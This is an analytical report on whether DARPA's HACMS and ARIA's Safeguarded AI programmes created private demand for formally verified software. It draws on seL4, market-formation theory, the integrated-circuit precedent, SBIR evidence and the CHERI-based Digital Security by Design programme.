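# Government programmes for provably secure software and safe AI: whether DARPA's HACMS and ARIA's Safeguarded AI created paying customers

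## What the two programmes set out to do, and how to tell whether they created demand

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proofs to show that a computer system meets a written specification. Researchers have worked on it for decades, but for most of that time companies rarely bought it, because proofs took years and few people could write them. Two public agencies have since funded it on a large scale. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) from 2012 to 2017 and put verified software on a small drone and a helicopter. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI in mid-2024, at first to show that AI could help run power grids or drug supply chains under mathematical guarantees. Both agencies wanted other organisations to take the technology further once public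 funding ended. Evidence that the technology worked does not show that anyone did so or paid for it.

### What a proof rules out, and what it leaves open

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Take a routine in a drone's software that receives a throttle command, a whole number x, and passes a number on to the motor. Its specification has two clauses: the output always lies between 0 and 100, and whenever x already lies between 0 and 100, the output equals x. The program is three lines long:

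```
if x < 0, output 0
if x > 100, output 100
otherwise, output x
```

The proof has three cases. If x is below 0, the output is 0, which is in range, and the second clause does not apply. If x is above 100, the output is 100, and the same reasoning holds. Otherwise, x is from 0 to 100, and the program outputs it unchanged, which satisfies both clauses. A proof checker, itself a small program, confirms that no case is missing and that each step follows.

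If the programmer had typed 1000 instead of 100 in the second line's test, a tester who tried −5, 50 and 2000 would still get the right answer every time. The proof would fail, because an x of 500 would go straight to the motor. On a typical processor x can take more than four billion values, and a finished proof covers them all, including any that an attacker might choose.

The same reasoning, applied to longer specifications, rules out the errors that attackers most like to find. One is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage used one to take over a car in 2011. They doctored a song so that it played normally on a PC but triggered an overflow in the car's CD player, which then ran the researchers' code.

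A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be incomplete or wrong. If the throttle routine's specification had omitted the second clause, a program that always outputs 0 would have met it, but the drone could not have taken off. Even the full specification does not help if the motor actually burns out at 80.

Proofs also rest on assumptions. A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must be correct for its guarantees to hold, including parts that engineers assume correct and do not prove. For the throttle routine, these include the processor and the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. CompCert, a C compiler that the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy proved correct, shows why it matters which parts a proof covers. In 2011 John Regehr tested various C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported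 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. Fisher and colleagues trace the CompCert bugs to a part of the compiler that the proof had not covered and to an inaccurate model of the hardware. Testing that used about six years of processor time revealed no wrong translation in the verified core.

Attackers can sometimes get in without a bug, by exploiting a weak password or a careless user. Fisher and colleagues set these attacks aside and address only implementation errors.

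Full verification is the most demanding of a family of techniques called formal methods. In 2017, specialists with doctorates could fully verify programs of around 100,000 lines. Facebook's Infer, a simpler tool from the same family, scans millions of lines of code a day without expert help, but it establishes only a couple of simple properties. Any count of customers should therefore separate users of tools like Infer from buyers of full verification, because a company that runs such a tool on its phone app has not bought the kind of proof that HACMS paid for.

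### seL4

Because proof is expensive, it makes sense to use it on components that much other software depends on. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. An operating system's kernel runs with full control of the processor, so a mistake there can expose everything else. A microkernel keeps the kernel as small as possible, and seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C. Researchers at the Australian institute NICTA, later Data61, published the first proof of seL4 in 2009, three years before HACMS began.

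By 2017 the team had also proved that the C code always does what its specification requires, which rules out buffer overflows and several related faults. They proved that a program running on seL4 cannot change data it has no right to change, or gain rights beyond those the system's designers allowed it, and that, with the right configuration, programs in separate compartments cannot pass information to one another. They also showed that the machine code behaves as the C code does, so the proofs do not depend on the compiler being correct.

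These guarantees don't extend to the programs that run on top of the kernel. A camera application on seL4 may be as full of bugs as it was before, but an attacker who takes it over stays in its compartment. That has some commercial appeal, because a manufacturer can keep most of its old software and rebuild only the critical part. seL4 is modestly slower than an unverified rival. On the standard test of passing a message between programs, Fisher and colleagues give 227 processor cycles for seL4 against 206 for the rival. The proof, however, took 11 person-years, compared with two to design and write the program.

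### The two programmes in outline

HACMS opened with a meeting for bidders on 21 February 2012, where the programme manager, Kathleen Fisher, presented the plan set out in DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012). The aim was to build high-assurance vehicles, meaning ones with strong evidence, often proof, for their key safety and security properties. The threat model, which lists what attackers are assumed to know and be able to do, gave them the whole design and the source code but no physical access to the vehicle. The researchers also assumed that the hardware was correct. Three phases of 18 months followed, and the final demonstration took place in April 2017, according to *SMACCM*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. By then a red team, professional attackers whom DARPA had brought in to break the vehicles, had failed to break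 the verified versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *DARPA seeks to beef up embedded computer system security* reported at the launch that the tools were meant for the commercial as well as the defence software sector. Fisher and colleagues later described the sequence they hoped for: military buyers would begin to require proofs, contractors would learn to produce them to win the work, and the same firms would then use that skill on civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers.

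The programme's cost has to be added up from DARPA's annual budget books, and comes to about $106m on one budget line for fiscal years 2012 to 2017. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2013) gives $8.3m for 2012, and DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) gives $16.1m for 2013. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) gives $23.9m for 2014 and an estimate of $24.0m for 2015. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017) gives $20.5m for 2016 and an estimate of $13.0m for 2017. The total is approximate because the 2015 and 2017 figures are estimates and DARPA's plans for the programme changed. In early 2015 the agency requested $34.5m for 2016, about $14m more than it later recorded.

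Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59m, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, and runs until the end of 2027. *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann's thesis of May 2026, says the programme originally aimed to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". The applied work began with cyber-physical systems, in which software steers a physical process such as a grid or a factory, and ARIA has since turned it towards cybersecurity. Specifications for physical systems differ in kind from seL4's. One might set an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, and the proof then depends on a mathematical model of the grid or factory. Ammann looks for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once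 mature, and expects other people to produce the most important ones after the programme has ended. The two programmes are also directly linked, since the thesis cites HACMS as evidence that the approach can work and Kathleen Fisher is now ARIA's chief executive.

### Beachheads, and what public money adds

The sequence that Fisher and colleagues hoped for, from military contractors to makers of pacemakers, resembles what business strategists call a beachhead market, a small first market whose customers pay for an immature product and so fund its improvement for larger markets. Geoffrey Moore, a consultant to technology companies, popularised the idea in *Crossing the Chasm* (1991). Moore argued that enthusiasts will buy an unfinished product for what it might become, while mainstream customers wait until they see people like themselves using it. Using the Normandy landings of 1944 as his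 model, he advised companies to concentrate on one narrow group with a pressing problem, solve that problem completely, and use those customers as references to win neighbouring groups.

Demonstrations, subsidised sales and protected niches can all be mistaken for a beachhead. A demonstration shows that the product works, but it can succeed without anyone buying anything. A subsidy may bring real customers, but someone else pays part of the price, and those customers may leave when the support ends. A protected niche is the hardest to distinguish from a beachhead. Its customers spend their own money year after year, perhaps because a rule requires them to or because their needs are unusual, but the product never becomes cheaper or more general and nobody else wants it. A supplier can do well in such a niche for decades, so only sales outside it would show that it had been a beachhead.

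Sales alone do not prove that a public programme caused them. Economists use "additionality" for activity or private spending that would not have happened without the public money. Crowding out happens when public money replaces private spending that would have happened anyway. Suppose an agency gives a drone maker £1m to verify its flight software. If the company had planned to spend nothing on this, the whole £1m of work is additional. If it had set aside £600,000 for the same work and now spends that on marketing, the grant has crowded out £600,000 of the company's own spending on verification and added only £400,000.

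ARIA requires a programme to pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", as Ammann puts it. Whether a programme made that difference is hard to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. seL4 and CompCert both existed before HACMS, and Fisher and colleagues say the two were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme at all. So a company that buys seL4 today is not necessarily a customer HACMS created. There was also some private demand for formal methods. Facebook had built and deployed Infer, and engineers at Amazon Web Services had adopted a technique for finding rare design errors that testing missed.

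### Four signs of demand

Four observable signs, each harder to meet than the one before, separate a technical success from a market:

1. The technology works under hard conditions. People with a reason to break it have tried, on real equipment and with a stated threat model.
2. Someone outside the programme spends their own money on it. The agency does not count, nor do contractors spending what the agency paid them. Much of the HACMS software is free to download, so downloads prove little; a company that assigns salaried engineers to it, or pays for support, is spending money.
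3. They keep buying without subsidy. A single trial may come out of an innovation budget that exists for trying things. Renewals and follow-on orders show that the product earned its price.
4. Use spreads to a different kind of customer. A second air force would be welcome, but a maker of medical devices would tell far more, because it has other regulators, other budgets and no military reason to buy.

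An agency's opinion of its own work is not evidence of demand. In December 2023, DARPA chose HACMS as its most impactful programme with ten years' hindsight, according to Trustworthy Systems. DARPA's *HACMS* case study says the tools have "transitioned" to parts of government and to defence and commercial industry. In defence usage, transition means moving a research result into a system that someone buys and uses. The case study names no buyers or prices, so it gives a reason to look for sales but does not document any.

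Government spending needs care because the same state can be both sponsor and customer. With a research grant or contract, an agency pays people to find out whether something can be done. It will not use the result itself, and it may be satisfied with a prototype and a report. A purchaser has a job to do, could have bought something else, and must use the product afterwards. When an aircraft office buys verified software with money it could have spent on engines or spare parts, it shows what the software is worth to it. That purchase counts as outside money, even though taxpayers fund both the office and the research agency. It does not settle whether the market will grow, since a defence ministry may be an unusual buyer that sustains only a protected niche.

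The type of budget account helps to distinguish a sale from a research project. DARPA funded HACMS as applied research, whereas the US armed services buy most finished equipment from procurement accounts. The account type is not decisive, because a service can also use its own development money to adapt a product it plans to field. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced that the Air Force would use a DARPA programme to put tools based on formal methods on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone. This work is a sale if the Air Force pays for it from its own budget, but another research project if DARPA pays.

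## The view that a public demonstration can start a market

Supporters of programmes like HACMS think that verified software has far more potential customers than actual ones, but that no single company has enough reason to win them over. They argue that a public agency can take the first step by showing that the technology works on a real vehicle. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards made this case for HACMS in their 2017 paper. All three had managed HACMS, according to *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award*, an announcement by Galois, one of the programme's main contractors. They therefore knew the programme well and had a stake in its reputation.

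### Why companies would spend too little on their own

Much of the work behind a proof is useful to people who did not pay for it. Proving something about a program's machine code requires a mathematical model of what each processor instruction does. Fisher and colleagues note that such models take a great deal of labour to build but that many applications can share them. Suppose a model costs £5m to build and would save each of ten software companies £1m. Together they would save £10m, but a company that built it alone would lose £4m, so each has reason to wait for another to pay. The seL4 team also did work that others could reuse, spending nine person-years on improving the proof tools in addition to the 11 it spent on the proof.

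Open-source licensing makes such costs harder to recover. DARPA planned from the start to make the HACMS tools publicly available. Free tools spread faster, and outsiders can inspect them. But a company that had paid for the tools itself and released them the same way would have given them to its rivals, and could have charged only for extras such as support.

Buyers also struggle to see what they would be paying for. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described this problem with used cars: if buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, they offer an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling. Two insulin pumps may look alike and deliver the same doses though only one has verified software, and a hospital that cannot tell them apart will probably buy the cheaper one. Even an expert would find it hard to price the difference. Fisher and colleagues point out that the safety industry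 can estimate the cost of failures because it treats them as random and independent, whereas an attacker deliberately creates the conditions in which a system fails.

A public demonstration helps overcome some of the obstacles to starting a market. Before HACMS, nobody knew whether engineers could rebuild a helicopter's software around verified parts without making it fly worse. A company that paid to find out would have given its competitors the answer for free. A government agency can pay for that knowledge on everyone's behalf, and its red team gives buyers independent evidence. That evidence covers only the vehicle tested, so the maker of a verified insulin pump would still have to convince hospitals.

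The underinvestment argument is weaker for companies that run their own software on a huge scale, because they bear the cost of their own bugs. Amazon Web Services didn't need a government demonstration to adopt formal methods. A developer there who had seen what they could do ran a tutorial for coworkers. Fisher and colleagues report that the developer called the technique "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" instead of "formal methods", which helped the larger group to adopt it.

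Ammann's call for cybersecurity proposals, which ARIA published in May 2026, estimates that cyberattacks cost the world several trillion pounds a year. It attributes 30–40% of that to attacks on code alone, without phishing, other trickery or tampering with suppliers. On that basis, a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year to the world. If the underinvestment argument is right, customers would pay suppliers only a small part of that sum, so the estimate is stronger evidence for public spending than for future sales.

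### The virtuous cycle, premise by premise

Fisher and colleagues hoped that the quadcopter and the helicopter would "spur investment in the area". They called the path from military contracts to insulin pumps and pacemakers a "virtuous cycle". Insulin pumps were a natural example, because in 2011 a security researcher had shown how to hack one wirelessly to deliver the wrong dose. Their argument depends on several premises, any of which could be false.

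**This view assumes that doubt holds buyers back.** If buyers stayed away because they thought verified vehicles were impossible, a successful flight should change their minds. The premise fails if they accept the result but still decline because of price, delay or a lack of staff. Fisher and colleagues list these obstacles themselves. Verified software is usually somewhat slower, often lacks features and takes longer to reach the market, and a 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. A test flight removes none of these obstacles. According to Trustworthy Systems, HACMS also aimed to lower the cost of developing such systems, so its supporters were not relying on the flights alone.

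**Military agencies begin to require proofs.** At this point, someone other than the research agency commits money. In the last phase of HACMS, researchers studied existing military systems, including small ground robots, kits that make transport vehicles drive themselves, ship control panels, networked weapons and satellites. Each study ended in a report on which HACMS technologies would help, and some included a proof of concept. Such a study may lead to a purchase but is not itself a purchase. The premise would be wrong if the armed services went on for years ordering new vehicles and weapons without asking for proofs, or let contractors substitute ordinary testing.

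**Contractors build the skill themselves.** HACMS gave them some practice. Its researchers worked on pairs of vehicles, one open to everyone in the programme and one restricted to people with ties to the organisation behind that vehicle. Boeing's own researchers therefore had to take what the wider team had worked out on the quadcopter and apply it to the helicopter. If large contractors instead hired the same few specialist groups for every proof, the military would get its verified systems, but the contractors would have no new skill to use elsewhere.

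**The skill carries over to civilian products.** This is plausible for a company such as Rockwell Collins, which sold avionics to both air forces and airlines. Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, described its team's HACMS methods as improving critical systems in both military and commercial platforms. Medical devices are a harder case, because defence contractors such as Boeing do not make pacemakers. The skill would have to reach that industry through engineers who change jobs or specialist suppliers with customers in both industries. A kernel like seL4 can be moved from a drone to a drug pump largely unchanged, but someone has to write the specification of a safe dose from scratch. If companies with military proof contracts kept selling unverified civilian products, that would count against the premise. So would a pump maker that adopted verified software without help from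 people or tools with a defence background, because the military route would not have produced that civilian market.

Fisher and colleagues end their description with the civilian products. For the process to become a cycle, sales of those products would have to fund better tools, which would make the next military requirement cheaper to meet. The cycle would remain incomplete if civilian customers appeared but research grants still paid to maintain the tools.

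In this account, a demonstration can start a market only by persuading a large purchaser, whose requirements then create the demand.

### The precedent of the integrated circuit

Supporters of public technology programmes often cite the integrated circuit as a case in which the state was such a purchaser. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor invented it in 1958 and 1959. It put several electronic components on one chip, but at first it cost far more than separate components. Two government projects, the Minuteman II nuclear missile and the computer that steered the Apollo spacecraft, paid the higher price because they needed its small size and reliability. Each Minuteman II guidance system used around 2,000 integrated circuits, according to Paul Ceruzzi's *A History of Modern Computing* (1998). Eldon Hall, who led the Apollo computer's hardware design,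 recalled in *Journey to the Moon* (1996) that Apollo took 60% of American integrated circuit output in 1963.

The economist John Tilton compiled the figures for the whole US industry in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971):

| Year | US production | Share for defence and space | Average price per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4m | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16m | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41m | 85% | $18.50 |
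| 1965 | $79m | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148m | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228m | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | $312m | 37% | $2.33 |

Dividing the value of production by price gives about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Large orders let manufacturers learn why so many chips were faulty and fix the process. As prices fell, makers of civilian computers and other equipment could afford the chips too. The government's share of the market fell, but its spending doubled from about $57m in 1965 to about $115m in 1968. This fits the definition used for beachheads, since the product became cheaper and different customers took it up. Prices might have fallen without Minuteman and Apollo, though probably later.

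HACMS only partly resembled this. The government bought integrated circuits in quantity, for equipment it meant to use, from companies that had already invented them. DARPA mainly paid for research, and received software, reports and a few modified vehicles. The $57m the government spent on circuits in 1965 is worth more than $400m in 2017 prices, around four times what DARPA spent on HACMS in six years. To follow the precedent, the armed services would have had to order verified software for whole fleets.

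Even then, the price might not have fallen in the same way. Each chip has to be manufactured, so manufacturers can learn something from even the millionth order. A proof only has to be finished once, and further copies of seL4 cost almost nothing to make, so an order for a thousand copies would give its developers income but little practice. The closest equivalent to the Minuteman contracts would be a long series of orders for different verified programs, each of which put the tools to use and trained more people.

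### ARIA's three routes to impact

Fisher now has a second chance to test the idea. According to the Hertz Foundation's biographical page, *Kathleen Fisher*, she was a DARPA programme manager from 2011 to 2014, returned in 2021, and then became director of the agency's Information Innovation Office. She held that post when DARPA gave HACMS its award in 2023, and was one of the award's three recipients. In February 2026 she became chief executive of ARIA, more than a year after Safeguarded AI had begun. When ARIA announced her appointment, it credited HACMS with a blueprint that some of the world's largest technology companies now use to secure critical systems, but it did not name the companies.

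ARIA's case for Safeguarded AI uses HACMS to support a narrower claim, that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cited HACMS as proof of this in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), and suggested that AI could make the process faster and cheaper. Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, appealed for applicants to the cybersecurity call in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Ammann acknowledged there that formal methods "remain a specialist's instrument" and have not become an industry standard, nine years after HACMS ended. This is compatible with a few loyal customers, but hard to reconcile with a virtuous cycle that has spread widely.

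In a thesis of May 2026, Ammann sets out three ways Safeguarded AI might do better. Direct impact comes from the verified systems ARIA pays for, which users can compare with what they have now. Ecosystem impact comes from the open-source toolkit, which researchers, start-ups and AI companies could build on after the programme ends. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from this second route. Discursive impact is a change in what engineers, regulators and standards bodies believe is achievable, and therefore in what they attempt.

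For direct impact, ARIA is backing eight projects with £22m, according to its *Insights*. The call that led to them described adoption by users such as the operators of critical infrastructure as the programme's "ultimate test of success". It asked applicants how they would get their work into use, and offered introductions to users and investors. However, the call puts the teams that build verified software on research funding terms, and reserves commercial service terms for the red team. ARIA is therefore a customer for attacks on the software, but no customers for the software itself have come forward yet. A defence ministry can require proofs in the contracts for its own equipment, but ARIA has no such power. The direct route will have failed if no infrastructure operator has put its own money into a funded system within a few years of the projects' end in November 2027.

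The ecosystem route takes longer to judge. Dalrymple expected the companies that build the most advanced AI to want the toolkit as a source of difficult training tasks, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests. A company that spent its own computing budget on this would be a real outside user, even if it paid ARIA nothing. That company might well be American. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports that Fisher told a House of Lords committee that the benefits of working with US organisations outweighed the risks, and that keeping science companies in the UK was "not only Aria's responsibility". A British programme could therefore help create a market whose suppliers and customers are mostly abroad.

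Discursive impact is the hardest of the three to refute, because Ammann expects it to build slowly and changes of opinion leave little evidence. It could be tested if it appeared in documents with practical consequences, such as a technical standard that accepts proofs as evidence or a tender that requires them. The claim that the best applications will come later is also hard to refute, because a lack of customers in 2027 would not contradict it. Ammann's thesis also leaves open who will maintain the toolkit after the programme ends and how verified systems can reach commercial use without weakening the assurance that makes them valuable.

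## The view that public money takes the place of customers

Critics of public technology programmes would expect another public programme to maintain ARIA's toolkit after 2027. On this view, the specialist groups that build verified software have come to depend on research contracts. They design their tools to suit research agencies, cite the next agency as proof of adoption, and stop work when the grants end.

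The view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that public money keeps suppliers with few customers in business, which anyone can check by looking at who pays them. The second is that public money is the reason they have few customers, which is much harder to show.

### How a supplier comes to live on research contracts

Galois, one of the main HACMS contractors, is an employee-owned company of 110 people. Mike Dodds, one of its principal scientists, called it a "contract research shop" and an "R&D temp agency" in *Proofs in the Wild* (2024), and listed DARPA first among its clients.

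Such a company can have good reason to prefer research contracts to products. Suppose its engineers could spend a year turning a proof tool into something to sell. The work would cost £300,000 and have a one-in-four chance of earning £2m, so on average the company would gain £200,000. An agency then offers the company a research contract that would occupy the same engineers and bring a guaranteed profit of £250,000. The company takes the contract, and nobody builds the product, although it was worth attempting. The agency has hired the people who would have built it, even though no private investor has withdrawn any money.

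The economist Austan Goolsbee described a related effect in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Training a scientist takes years, so when public research spending rises, part of the money goes to higher salaries, which make research more expensive for companies that get no public support. Formal verification seems especially vulnerable to this because it has so few experts.

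Critics' favourite example is the US Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), which sets aside federal research money for small firms. They call some winners "SBIR mills", meaning companies that win award after award without seeking commercial sales or large military orders. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) report in *Opening up Military Innovation* that about three-quarters of the Defense Department's SBIR winners in 2019 had won an award in the previous three years, compared with about half at the Department of Energy. Scott Wallsten estimated in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (2000) that SBIR awards displaced companies' own research spending dollar for dollar.

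Research contracts may also shape what a supplier can offer. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, Dodds describes years of sales calls, most of which ended without a project. A typical client asks what it could get in a few months for a modest sum, and Galois often answers that it could write some definitions. When Dodds suggests four times as much time and eight times as much money, most clients don't call back. A proof delivers most of its value at the end, after the team has written the specification, trained people and perhaps built new tools, whereas testing finds some bugs in the first week. A research agency can wait several years for a theorem, so a supplier that works mainly for agencies is under less pressure to deliver value early.

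Such a supplier may also have few chances to learn what buyers want. Dodds describes a colleague's conversation with a leader at a company that makes high-assurance systems. The company was not interested in making its product more correct, because it did not win or lose sales on reliability or security. It did care about compliance testing, which required its engineers to write millions of tests by hand before it could sell anything. The company might have bought a tool that shortened this work, even if the tool proved nothing new.

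Cost is also hard to predict. Galois verified part of LibCrypto, the cryptographic library of Amazon Web Services (AWS), with one proof for a set of fixed key sizes and another for keys of any size. The two proofs sounded nearly identical, but the more general one took almost as much work again as the first. The team also had to agree on a page of 30 or 40 caveats about what the proofs meant. An agency that funds research expects such surprises, but a company with a release date has to budget for them.

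Critics can also point out that DARPA followed HACMS with further programmes of its own, and that the seL4 group had to find a new host when CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, withdrew its support. If each adopter is another research sponsor, the technology can appear active for decades without evidence that customers would buy it.

Dodds's evidence is stronger for the claim that public money sustains suppliers than for the claim that it keeps customers away. Dodds notes that seL4, CompCert and HACL, a verified cryptographic library, "were funded as research efforts", but does not blame the funding for the lack of sales. Dodds thinks that engineers weigh costs and benefits fairly sensibly, and that most proposed proofs are worth less to them than other uses of the money. Many have not tried cheaper methods such as code review or a decent set of tests. On that account, cutting the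 grants would not bring in customers, because the proofs would cost as much as before, though it would probably make Galois smaller.

The LibCrypto work also counts against a strong version of the substitution view, since a company with DARPA at the head of its client list still took on a demanding commercial customer. But the customer was unusual, because its code had already gone through years of audits before Galois began. Dodds calls this pattern, in which proof comes last, after everything cheaper, "gold plating". It limits the market to a tiny number of critical components at rich and very cautious organisations.

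### What companies do when public money arrives

It is hard to tell whether public money displaces private spending, because governments often back industries that are already growing. Public and private research spending can therefore rise together without one causing the other.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, got round this by using defence budgets. When a country spends more on military research because of a new threat, industries such as aerospace receive extra money for reasons that have little to do with their commercial prospects. Moretti and colleagues used predicted changes in defence research spending to isolate that part of public funding, then looked at what companies spent on research afterwards. Their data covered industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual firms in France.

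They found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by 5% to 6%, an effect known as crowding in. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, reported 4.3% for defence research, based on an early draft of the analysis. Both figures contradict the idea that public research money generally drives out private research money.

Howell and colleagues studied individual companies, and their results are less reassuring for public agencies. In its SBIR competitions, the Air Force traditionally asked for specific items, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a company could propose anything the Air Force might need. Evaluators independently scored every proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential, and the Air Force made awards down the ranking as far as the budget allowed.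 Companies just above the cutoff closely resemble those just below it, so if the winners do better afterwards, the award is the likely reason. This method, known as regression discontinuity, is about as close as such a programme can come to assigning awards at random.

Howell and colleagues, one of whom worked for the Air Force, used it to study 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of later getting a defence contract outside SBIR by 11.4 percentage points, or 69% of the sample average. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by about 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a narrowly specified award had no positive effect on any of these. It raised the chance of winning further SBIR awards by about three times the sample average, but this estimate was only weakly significant.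 The narrow awards were also larger, paying about $150,000 in the first phase, compared with $50,000 for the open awards.

To test whether the open competitions had simply attracted better or younger firms, the economists looked at 507 firms that had applied to a narrow competition before entering an open one. An open award also raised these firms' chance of an outside defence contract, by 15.1 percentage points. Narrow topics that drew more varied proposals also increased patenting more than very specific ones did. The economists think openness works partly because companies can offer the military something they are already developing for private buyers, and can then show investors that a large customer is interested.

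The critics' description fits awards for making exactly what an agency has specified. Winning one makes a firm more likely to win the next award but no more likely to find other work. Open awards from the same agency, made through the same selection process, did not have this effect, which suggests that dependence comes from the way an agency buys research and is not inevitable.

### Why the averages say less about proofs

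Both studies make it hard to argue that public money replaces private money as a general rule, but neither can show what happened in formal verification.

The Moretti result is a percentage of what companies already spend, so a field with few customers gets little extra private money even if the average applies to it exactly. Suppose public funding rises by 10% and private research rises by 5% in response. In a large industry where the government pays for £100m of research and companies pay for £400m, an extra £10m of public money adds £20m of private research. In a small field where the government pays for £90m and companies pay for £10m, an extra £9m adds only £0.5m. The average may not apply to such a field, since a shortage of trained people would push the response down.

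Research spending is also different from sales, and private research spending can rise while the state is still the only customer. A defence company that spends its own money on research in the hope of winning a government contract adds to the private total. Howell and colleagues cite work by Sharon Belenzon and Larisa Cioaca, which found that public research contracts draw in private research because companies expect the government to buy from them later without much competition.

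The Air Force study comes closer to measuring demand, but its main outcome includes any defence contract outside SBIR, whether or not it involves the technology that won the award. This could presumably include a research contract from DARPA, and the study would then count as adoption the same kind of public funding that critics say takes the place of customers. Venture capital is not a sale either, since investors invest in the prospect of customers.

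HACMS and Safeguarded AI also differ from the awards that Howell and colleagues compared, which were first awards to small firms. Both programmes paid for much larger projects, and the HACMS teams included Boeing. Each agency chose the technology first and looked for users afterwards, whereas a company in an open competition often starts from a product it already hopes to sell. In this respect, which seems to matter most, both programmes are closer to the narrow awards, although neither agency prescribed a product as narrowly as a coating to replace silver paint.

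### Digital Security by Design

Digital Security by Design, a British programme that ran from 2019 to 2025, is a more direct comparison. Industry was supposed to share the cost from the start. The programme promoted CHERI, a way of building processors that protects memory. The University of Cambridge and the US research institute SRI developed CHERI with DARPA funding from 2010.

CHERI changes how a processor handles pointers, the values that tell a program where in memory to find something. An ordinary pointer is little more than an address, so it does nothing to stop a buffer overflow, such as writing a 101-byte song title into a 100-byte space. CHERI replaces the pointer with a "capability", which combines the address with the limits of the memory it may reach and the operations it permits. The processor checks these limits and permissions at every use, and blocks the write of byte 101.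 The bug is still in the program, but an attacker cannot use it to overwrite neighbouring memory. CHERI enforces, while the program runs, a property that a proof would establish in advance. Memory errors of this general kind account for around 70% of reported vulnerabilities.

UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which the consultancy RSM wrote for the UK's main research funding body, explains why the market had not produced such a processor. Hardware makers would not build the chips until there was software for them, and programmers would not write that software until the chips existed. Customers were largely unaware of the problem and asked for neither the chips nor the software. Supporters of public demonstrations expect them to help in cases like this.

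The government put in £70m at first and expected at least £117m from industry. Of the £70m, £37.5m went to a project led by Arm, the British company whose designs are in most mobile phones. Arm and its university partners built Morello, a prototype that added CHERI to one of Arm's powerful processors. Light Blue Touchpaper (2019), a blog by Cambridge security researchers, carried the announcement. UKRI later added £13.5m and now puts industry's total contribution at £270m.

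The evaluation, completed in July 2025, counted £238m of private money by then, twice the target, and divided it by type:

| Type | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | £4.4m | Companies' agreed share of the cost of projects with a grant |
| Accompanying | £102m | Extra spending on those projects, mostly by Arm on Morello |
| Aligned | £132m | Related research without a programme grant, by companies such as Microsoft and Google |
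| Follow-on | £190m (forecast, not in the total) | Plans to bring the results to market |

This counts against the view that companies take part in such programmes mainly for the grants. Arm appears to have spent more than twice what its whole project received, and Microsoft did substantial work without programme money. But none of the £238m came from a customer buying a product. Only the follow-on spending was meant to bring products to market, and in 2025 it was still a forecast. UKRI's evaluators calculated that even if all of it went ahead, the total would reach about £429m, well below the programme's target of £800m by 2027.

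The figures also cannot show how much of the private spending happened because of the programme. RSM and UKRI agreed at the outset not to use a comparison group, because there were too few projects and because they believed the industry would not develop such hardware on its own. That belief is plausible, but an evaluation would need to test it. Counting spending as "aligned" relies on a judgement that the programme had prompted the work, and some of Microsoft's research might have happened anyway.

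Smaller companies were less willing to pay their own way. Over six rounds, the programme lent boards and gave support to 51 businesses, 46 of which received project funding. The five unfunded businesses all joined in the first two rounds. The target was for 200 companies to evaluate the boards favourably, and the evaluators concluded that the programme had almost certainly missed it. Funded projects produced 31 pieces of software, none of which had become a commercial product.

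The plan to bring CHERI to a mass market also failed. Arm was supposed to include it in a standard design, so that the makers of mobile operating systems could then adopt it. According to UKRI's evaluators, projects had to change less than 0.1% of their code to use CHERI, but across a whole mobile operating system and its applications even that was too much work unless a major supplier demanded it. CHERI would also have competed for space on the chip with features that Arm's customers had requested. Arm spent around £100m on a prototype but evidently decided that its customers did not want CHERI enough. It says it remains interested.

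A cheaper route came from outside the original plan. In September 2022 Microsoft announced that it had adapted CHERI to microcontrollers, the small processors inside industrial equipment, sensors and medical devices. It used RISC-V, an open processor standard that companies can use without paying for a licence. This private research led the programme to redirect public money to lowRISC, a non-profit engineering company in Cambridge, to develop test boards based on the work. One of these boards sells for about £340.

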